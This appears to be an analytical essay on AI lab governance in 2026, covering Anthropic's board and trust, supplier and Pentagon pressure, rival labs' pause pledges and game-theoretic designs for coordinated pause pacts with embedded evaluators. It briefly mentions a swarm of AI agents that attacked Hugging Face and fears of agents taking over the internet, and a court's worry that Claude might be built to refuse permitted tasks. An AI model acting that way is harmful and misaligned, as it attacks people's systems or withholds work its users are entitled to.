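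A public benefit corporation's directors may give up profit for safety, but they are rarely required to. A board could justify pausing training as a way to protect the public, or justify continuing on the grounds that the public is safer with a careful company in the lead. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, so the people a dangerous model might harm cannot.

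Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to choose directors who will take the public purpose seriously. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and can remove a majority of the board. Trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

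The Trust's control is also weaker than its right to a majority suggests. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed a seven-seat board with one of the Trust's four seats vacant. The remaining directors could split three to three, and the chief executive would then break the tie. The Trust could fix this by filling the seat. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which is a more lasting limit. Many of those employees own shares, so they would not be neutral about a decision that lowered the share price.

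Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and the Trust did not prevent it. The trustees may have agreed with the change. A body without shares can resist directors who want to sacrifice safety for profit, but Anthropic argued that stopping alone would make the world less safe. Trustees who cared only about humanity could accept that argument, and the trustees depend heavily on the company for the evidence they need to judge it.

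The Trust's most direct power over a future release is its right to reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. Rejecting one would be strong evidence that the Trust can hold Anthropic to its commitments, though the board could later remove that right.

Anthropic's founders will lose their extra votes if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain at the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after most of the founders have left. Outside shareholders would then have more voting power but would need several years to replace the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point.

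### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

A cloud company could enforce a pledge much more forcefully than most shareholders. It could write Alder's safety framework into their contract and stop supplying training chips if Alder released a model without the promised filters. If Alder then spent six months finding other chips, it would lose more from the delay than it had gained by breaking the pledge. Few suppliers can provide computing power on this scale, so the threat would be credible if the supplier were willing to carry it out.

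But suppliers make money when developers train and sell more models. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered financing to help Anthropic pay for it. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November. Broadcom now stands to gain from Anthropic's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder, and if it lends the money, it will also depend on Anthropic to repay the loan.

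Long contracts can make a pause more expensive too. If Alder has agreed to pay $300 million a month for training chips, it still owes $1.2 billion during a four-month pause. It could use some of the chips to serve customers, which would help a company as short of computing power as OpenAI was in September. But a developer that has rented chips to train a much larger model will be under pressure to train it.

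Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns part of it and competes with it through Gemini. In November it paid about $10 billion for more shares, which left $10 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request, down from $20 billion. If Anthropic had to stop, Google would gain as a rival but lose as a supplier and investor.

If Google cut off Anthropic over a broken pledge, many people would suspect it of using safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor. The decision would also draw attention to Google DeepMind's own commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers think DeepMind has weakened. A supplier with no shares in the developer and no models of its own would be more believable, but it would still lose a very large customer, perhaps to a competing supplier.

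Partners that sell a developer's models could take the milder step of refusing to offer a model that lacks certain safeguards. They would need to care more about those safeguards than the developer does. But Anthropic had to make sure that its partners ran its weapons filters.

### Customers and the Pentagon's demand

Business customers want capable, reliable models and can often switch to a rival's within weeks. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered slow by its standards. He attributed the slow growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Customers may insist on safeguards that protect them, as the hospital chains did with Alder's filters, but they have less reason to insist on a pause that mostly protects other people and delays a product they want.

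The US Defense Department used its power as a customer to loosen Anthropic's safeguards. It began using versions of Claude made for national security work in March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with its models.

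In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks without human control, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated how much AI could find out about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

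Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that the first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, while the second implied that the company was essential to it.

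Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments that already relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were removing Claude.

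Yet the government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior defense official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Claude Mythos. At the time, no other model was clearly as good at finding security flaws.

### What OpenAI and its staff did

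OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the deal ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons restriction applied where law or department policy already required human control, so it gave OpenAI less of an independent veto than Anthropic had wanted. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

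Some employees at rival companies sided with Anthropic. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. More than thirty OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later supported Anthropic in a court brief. Retired senior military officers and the American Civil Liberties Union also offered briefs in the case (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2026). The letter did not stop OpenAI from making its deal, but the attention may have helped improve the wording on surveillance.

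### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, a federal judge suspended the first designation and the wider ban in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The department was free to choose another supplier, but it had no adequate basis for claiming that Anthropic might sabotage its models. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the department could test each new model before installing it.

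The appeals court in Washington, D.C., by contrast, declined in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the needs of a military at war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and within the contract, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

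The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It also told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whatever the courts decide.

### Why Anthropic kept these limits and dropped its pause

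On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company published the policy that removed its promise to pause development. Within a week, the same leaders accepted a heavy penalty to keep two limits on use.

Part of the difference was how much Anthropic stood to lose. The agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average, less than 0.2% of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Losing it didn't delay the next model, whereas a long pause could have pushed Anthropic out of the group of leading developers. Claude's rise to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend was also some compensation.

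Anthropic could have lost much more, though. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the military, so a literal ban on commercial activity with Anthropic could have cut off much of its computing power. The Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Anthropic had refused before it knew that. Its main suppliers kept supplying it, and Google and Broadcom were buying its shares in November. This support kept Anthropic in business while it defended a limit, but it also served the suppliers' financial interests.

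The limits were also easier to apply. Anthropic had to refuse any contract that dropped two named restrictions, and everyone could see whether it did. It did not have to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold or decide how long to wait.

Anthropic's refusal meets much of the test for a binding commitment, because the company accepted a clear disadvantage when giving way would have benefited it. It is harder to show that the commitment caused the refusal. Amodei said that dropping the limits would contradict Anthropic's values, and he might have refused even if the limits had never appeared in a contract. But he had also argued publicly for firm limits in January, so retreating a month later would have been very embarrassing.

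Limits on use do not always last. Google removed its pledge on weapons in 2025, after the market for military AI had grown, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a developer can keep a few specific limits, even against a very powerful customer, if doing so doesn't stop it from building its next model.

It is less certain how much the refusal protected anyone, because OpenAI's deal gave the department another supplier almost immediately. Anthropic held to the limits even though it could have argued, as it did about pausing, that a less careful company would take its place. Google and OpenAI staff addressed this weakness in their letter, since the department could have replaced one developer that refused its terms much more easily than all of them.

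## What rival labs have promised to do if others do the same

A long pause would cost Anthropic much more than the Pentagon contract did. In 2026, executives at several labs said they would welcome a pause or a slower pace if their rivals joined in, but most of these statements are opinions or predictions. Anthropic is the only leading developer that has written a promise to delay on such terms into its safety framework. OpenAI made an older promise of a rather different kind.

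### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

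The rival would only have to be careful and ahead to trigger this promise, without holding anything back. Stepping aside could still do a lot of good, because a leader with a close competitor has a reason to cut its precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, three teams with full enmity and public information might have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If the second team drops out, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival grows from 0.1 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster falls from 90% to 50%.

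OpenAI left the details of its promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival to "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It didn't say who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, so presumably OpenAI would do both. In a close race, it could easily decide that the promise did not apply. For example, if it gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 55%, it could argue that the rival was not clearly going to get there first. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which gave it a reason to keep competing.

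In late April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The 2018 charter was still on its website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound, and a rival would be unwise to count on the promise.

### The three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy covers three situations. In two of them, the company promises to delay if necessary, but only for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has become at least twice as fast as it was without much help from AI, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

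In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That sounds close to the second test, a doubling of the pace, but Anthropic decides when that has happened. Neither promise to delay applies until Anthropic decides that a model has passed one of the tests or soon will.

One of these promises applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is five months ahead and needs eight months to make its model safe. If its rivals keep going, it will wait somewhat less than five months and then proceed with the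 safety work unfinished.

This promise is also harder to trigger than to end. Anthropic has to wait only if there is "clear evidence" that nobody is close behind, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing it has a lead. If the leading labs stay as close as they were in autumn 2026, the promise will probably never take effect.

The other promise to delay, a pledge to match competitors' precautions, comes closer to "we will wait if you wait". It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, has contained the risk of catastrophe.

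A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from this promise. A careful but secretive one would too, because Anthropic needs positive evidence of safety. If Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each of five relevant competitors, it has a 33% chance of getting it about all five. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its "best judgment".

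Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly by presuming its rivals were careful unless it had strong evidence that one was not. But then a reckless company could hold Anthropic back by hiding its own conduct while racing ahead, the outcome Anthropic most wants to avoid. The existing wording at least gives a careful rival a reason to publish its safety arguments, since they could help hold Anthropic to the same standard.

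The third scenario is the most likely to apply soon, because it requires only one competitor to act and covers today's models. If a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. OpenAI's monitoring of every use of Astra with tools might qualify, if Anthropic judged it better than its own. However, Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" its models in this case.

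### From Davos to the September essay

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in work on bigger models if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He had long hoped that the world's best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory. But he said that even a pause by the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

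Hassabis was answering a question about what he would advocate, and he didn't say that Google DeepMind would stop. One unwilling country could also keep his condition from being met. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that Amodei said at the same meeting that he would prefer a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* summarised a more practical proposal that Hassabis made in July, under which labs would share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light.

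The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, came closer to a conditional pledge in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It imagined systems that could verify that developers worldwide had slowed down and that none was secretly using the slowdown to overtake the rest. If such systems existed, the Institute wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other leading developers verifiably did so too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage and responds with some sarcasm, on the grounds that the American economy now depends on AI.

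The Institute's statement has no capability threshold, so it could apply to current models, unlike the two promises to delay in the appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. However, the word "expect" makes the statement a prediction. Anthropic had a good opportunity to turn it into a promise when it revised the policy on 8 July, but none of the five changes it made did so.

OpenAI's plan, also published in June, promised even less. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) favoured an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. They did not promise that OpenAI would slow down, and they listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. In *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, The Decoder found this combination awkward.

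By September OpenAI was promising more, though it did not make its promises conditional on what rivals did. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

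Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic immediately to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress would require coordination between companies in democracies, with government support, and later between governments. Berkowitz reported that Amodei also thought democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China.

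Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier, and ABC News reported that he would follow Anthropic on evaluators. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

The table separates what each of them undertook to do from what they thought should happen.

| Speaker | Committed to | Favoured or expected |
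|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January to September | Nothing specific | A pause that everyone joins; a standards body; the direction of Amodei's essay |
| Anthropic Institute, June | Research on ways to verify a slowdown | Slowing or pausing if others near the frontier verifiably did |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | No slowdown | An international body able to slow development |
| Pachocki and Lehane, September | Withholding scaling "as needed"; work on voluntary standards | Voluntary slowdowns across the industry; shared rules on when to slow or stop |
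| Amodei, September | Access for outside evaluators | Joint limits on the rate of progress |
| Altman, September | Access for outside evaluators | Pacing the frontier; federal safety standards |
| Musk, September | Nothing specific | Amodei's position |

Nobody in the table promised to slow down by a definite amount if a named rival did.

### What the labs did after September

That evening David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they only wanted favourable regulation or votes.

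There had already been something of a lull in August. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared it to the yellow flag that forbids overtaking in a motor race, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement. The lull did not last. In October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which the public could not yet use, only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable on Epoch AI's index, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Google also released two more models.

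None of these releases broke a promise, because nobody had promised to release less. But the leading labs were still responding to each other's models within days, so they had evidently not stopped racing. In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering, which went ahead that November.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, and in November Anthropic delayed a pretraining run and paused the general release of new advanced models. The executives had mostly called for joint restraint, but both companies acted unilaterally, without waiting for a rival to go first, and the restraint was fairly short. This partly meets Sacks's challenge.

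Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow research. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. One option under discussion was to keep future models for internal use. A lab that did this could look slower from outside while it used those models to build better ones.

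### Whether a promise that may never apply is worth anything

After Davos, the journalist Robert Wright objected that Hassabis had said something "pretty easy", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree to a pause soon. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, announces that it will stop for six months if all its rivals verifiably do the same. Stopping would cost it $3 billion, but it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the others will agree, so the promise has an expected cost of $30 million. Alder gets the good publicity straight away. The promise also can't pass the test of binding until its condition is met, because Alder has given up nothing before then.

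One reply is that public statements create common knowledge, meaning that each company knows the others are willing, knows that the others know this about it, and so on. John Schulman gave a version of this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Common knowledge could matter a great deal in the assurance game, where a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If two companies are willing to hold back but each thinks the other is only 30% likely to, both will race. If public promises raise each estimate to 60%, both will hold back, even though neither has become more cautious.

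A company can gain from promising to hold back if its rivals do, even if it intends to race. In the assurance game, it gets 2 points by racing while its rival holds back, but only 1 if both race. A dishonest company would therefore make the same announcement as an honest one, so its rival has little reason to believe either. In a prisoner's dilemma, the announcement would fail even if the rival believed it.

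The September statements are worth somewhat more than the answer at Davos. Four rivals publicly backed the same essay on the same day, so any that later rejected a specific proposal would have to explain why. But Schulman had in mind common knowledge of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms", which is much weaker than knowing that a rival will stop.

The executives may not have agreed on what they were endorsing. Berkowitz wondered at the time whether they meant the same thing by "slow". One lab could mean a two-week wait before it uses a new model in research, and another could mean a year without larger training runs. On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) still began *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by asking what it means to pace the frontier.

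The promises on record also depend on different conditions. Anthropic's promise that comes closest to being mutual depends on the safety arguments of all its relevant competitors, while OpenAI's depends on OpenAI's view of its own models. If OpenAI stopped training, no written promise would oblige Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI to stop too.

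## How a conditional pledge between rivals could be designed to hold

A pledge to slow down by a set amount if named rivals do the same would have to specify who signs it, what triggers the restraint, what the signers must then do, how they check on each other, what the penalty for cheating is, and when the restraint ends. The White House accord that six American companies signed in September specifies only some of these terms. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

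### Signing only if the others sign

Rivals could start with an assurance contract, under which a promise takes effect only when enough others have made it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. Someone who helps to build it when nobody else does loses 100. If everyone helps, each person gains 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950. Each person does better by staying at home whatever the others do, so nobody builds the dike and the town floods.

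The mayor then announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. A volunteer whose neighbours stay away now loses nothing, but a shirker can still get 950 instead of 900. If work will begin only once everyone in town has signed, nobody gains by shirking, because one refusal means there is no dike. Everybody signing is then a stable outcome, but so is nobody signing, because a person who expects one neighbour to refuse has no reason to sign.

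Tabarrok's solution is to pay the signers if the contract fails. People who expect it to fail will sign for the payment, and people who expect it to succeed will sign to get the dike. A foundation or government could make the same offer to AI labs. The payment would only have to cover the trouble of signing, which is small compared with the cost of a pause. But the offer would not persuade a company that prefers racing to having everyone stop, like the follower in the unequal game.

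Neighbours building a dike can see who is helping, but a lab could sign a pledge to pause, wait for its rivals to stop and then train a model in secret. In the prisoner's dilemma, an assurance contract removes the risk of moving first, because no company has to hold back until its rivals have promised to do the same. But once the pact is in force, each signer still gets 4 points for cheating while its rivals comply, and only 3 for keeping its word.

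### Who has to sign

A pact between the two leading developers would be the easiest to negotiate, but a third company could overtake them both. A pact among all developers would prevent that, but any of them could block it by refusing to sign. If each company independently has an 80% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 51% with three companies and 21% with seven.

Who has to sign the pact should probably depend on how long it lasts. A company that is six months behind cannot overtake anyone during a three-month pause, so the pact can start without it. In autumn 2026, a three-month pact might have needed only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while a year-long pact would have needed the best Chinese labs too.

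The leader should not write the terms alone, because its rivals may suspect that it only wants to protect its position.

### What sets off the restraint

Signers could agree to stop on a certain date, after a serious incident, or when a model crosses a capability threshold. A date has no connection to the danger, and waiting for an incident means some harm has already happened. A threshold tracks the danger most closely, but someone has to announce that a model has crossed it. Under a unilateral pledge, the company that makes the announcement is the only one that stops.

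In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers in AI governance, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing to address this problem. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They resume only after studying the dangerous ability and adding adequate safeguards. The four versions Alaga and Schuett described differ mainly in what makes the other developers pause. The last column of the table gives the most likely weakness of each.

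| Version | What makes the others stop | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | A rival can say that its own models are safe enough |
| Pausing agreement | A collective agreement to pause under certain conditions | A developer can hide a failed test |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every signer's models, and all pause if any model fails | The auditor needs access to every company |
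| Legal requirement | A law that obliges developers to run tests and pause | The law may not reach developers in other countries |

Events in August 2026 came close to testing a voluntary version of a conditional pledge. When OpenAI paused some work on Astra, Anthropic saw no need to pause its own models. Anthropic had never agreed to stop because of a result at another lab, and public pressure did not make it stop.

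A shared auditor looks more promising. A company whose model fails would lose less by admitting it, because its rivals would have to stop too. The auditor could also reject weak evidence from a trailing company that wanted to halt the leader.

But even an auditor can find a threshold hard to judge. One of the tests in Anthropic's policy is whether AI progress has become twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it.

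A pact would therefore work better with a cruder trigger, such as a score on a fixed set of tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A crude test will sometimes stop everyone too early, which might waste a few months. But if the signers can't agree whether a model has crossed the threshold, they may never stop.

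### What the signers must do

If the signers pledge to delay releases, rivals can easily see whether a company complies, but the company could still use the unreleased model in its research. A halt to all training would slow research much more, but it would also stop the small runs that safety researchers need, and the signers would argue about what counted as training.

A limit on the size of training runs would avoid some of these problems. It should cover the total computation in a run, not the number of chips, because 10,000 chips running for 100 days do as much work as 50,000 running for 20. Researchers also keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so the signers would have to lower the limit over time or make the pact short-term.

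If the pledge limits training runs to the size of the leader's largest completed run, the followers can still train up to that size. The leader gives up part of its advantage, so the followers have a reason to sign, much as they would if the leader paid them.

A company could still use its newest model to speed up research without a larger training run. The signers could agree to wait a fixed time, like the 14 days Anthropic is trying, before using a new model to help build the next one. Such a wait is simple to write down and check, but it ends whether or not the model is safe. A pact could require both a minimum wait and a passed safety test.

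### How quickly rivals must discover cheating

Suppose each signer gets 3 points a month while the pact holds. A signer that cheats gets 4 points a month until the others find out, after which everyone races and gets 1 point a month. Let *n* be the number of months before discovery and *d* the monthly discount factor, which is how much a point next month is worth today. If *d* is 0.9, a point in two months is worth 0.81 today.

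In the cheat's calculation, the first *n* months have a total weight of 1 − *d*ⁿ and all the later months have a weight of *d*ⁿ. Cheating is therefore worth an average of 4 × (1 − *d*ⁿ) + 1 × *d*ⁿ, or 4 − 3*d*ⁿ. Keeping the pact is worth 3, so restraint holds when

*d*ⁿ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

If *d* is 0.9, the others have to discover the cheating within about 10 months. If *d* is 0.8, they have just under 5.

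Evaluators don't need to be certain of catching a cheat by any particular date. If they have the same chance, *q*, of catching it each month, the condition becomes *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/2*d*. The minimum chance is then 12.5% a month when *d* is 0.8 and about 6% when *d* is 0.9, which seems achievable for people who work inside the company.

*d* may be much lower in an AI race than in most industries, where money next month is worth nearly as much as money today and *d* would be about 0.99. The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the race will still be undecided when the others carry out the threat. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance each month that someone will gain an unbeatable lead, its *d* is about 0.8. At 50% it is about 0.5, and the others would have to discover the cheating within about a month and a half.

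Cheating could also end the race sooner, with the cheat as the likely winner, which would make 4 points a month too low an estimate of the gain. If cheating were worth 8 points a month, the others would have only about three months to discover it, even with *d* at 0.9.

Some executives expect very rapid change. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. A company that expects its industry to look completely different in a year will not worry much about losing its rivals' cooperation next year. Pacts are therefore more likely to hold if companies sign them while the end of the race still seems far off.

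If the companies are in an assurance game, none of them gains by cheating and distrust is the only obstacle. *Co-ordinated contributions*, a game-theory text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that a visible first move or repeated dealings can overcome that distrust. Checks would still help, because a company can't be sure which game its rivals think they are playing.

### What outsiders can check

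Rivals can see for themselves whether a developer has kept a promise about releases, but computing power is harder to monitor. Chip suppliers and cloud companies know roughly how much of it a developer has bought or rented, but the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Someone usually has to be inside the company to learn what a training run is for, or whether researchers are using a forbidden model.

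Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In October, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

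Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made important redactions.

This is frustrating for anyone who wants to check METR's reasoning, but a partner in a pact could manage with less information. The partner mainly needs to know whether Anthropic has kept to the limit, and an evaluator can report that without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The partner then has to trust the evaluator, which is easier if that evaluator also works inside the partner's company.

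METR has shown that one organisation can assess several rivals at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's embedded assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In a pact, a delay could do more damage than a redaction, because the other signers may have only a few months to respond to cheating.

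The companies have also considered a rule that would make a shared evaluator impossible. Stan (2026) relays in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that one idea in their talks with reviewers was to ban anyone from working at two labs at once. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that reviewers would carry secrets to competitors. A better compromise might be for one evaluator to keep a separate team at each company and let the teams share only their verdicts.

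Evaluators also depend on the companies they check. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, though the company has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Donations fund METR, but it depends on the labs for access to their models. In its assessment of the four companies, a participant could leave without any announcement, and METR's need for good relations with them shaped the process.

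METR has nevertheless been willing to criticise its hosts. In May, it found that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). But an evaluator is in a weak position if it discovers cheating by a company that can end its access. The signers of a pact could pay evaluators from a common fund, guarantee their access for a fixed period, and treat expelling them as a breach.

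Elon Musk has proposed that rivals test each other's models before release. They would have the necessary skills and a strong motive to find faults, though perhaps also to exaggerate them. But tests of finished models would not reveal a secret training run.

### What a cheat would pay

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). If a developer is caught cheating, its rivals can start racing again. This penalty needs no court, but it also ends the restraint the pact was meant to provide.

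*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a more targeted penalty. Two developers race for a prize over many rounds. Safe development costs money and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and moves faster, at speed *s*, but the developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer commits and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does so also slows itself. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty.

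The model pairs up developers from a population of 100, who tend to copy whichever strategies do well. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development. If the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe development is best for the developers both individually and collectively. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they choose safety without any help. Between these thresholds, they would do better collectively if everyone were safe, but they drift towards unsafe development. If *s* is 1.5, this middle range runs from a risk of 33% to 78%.

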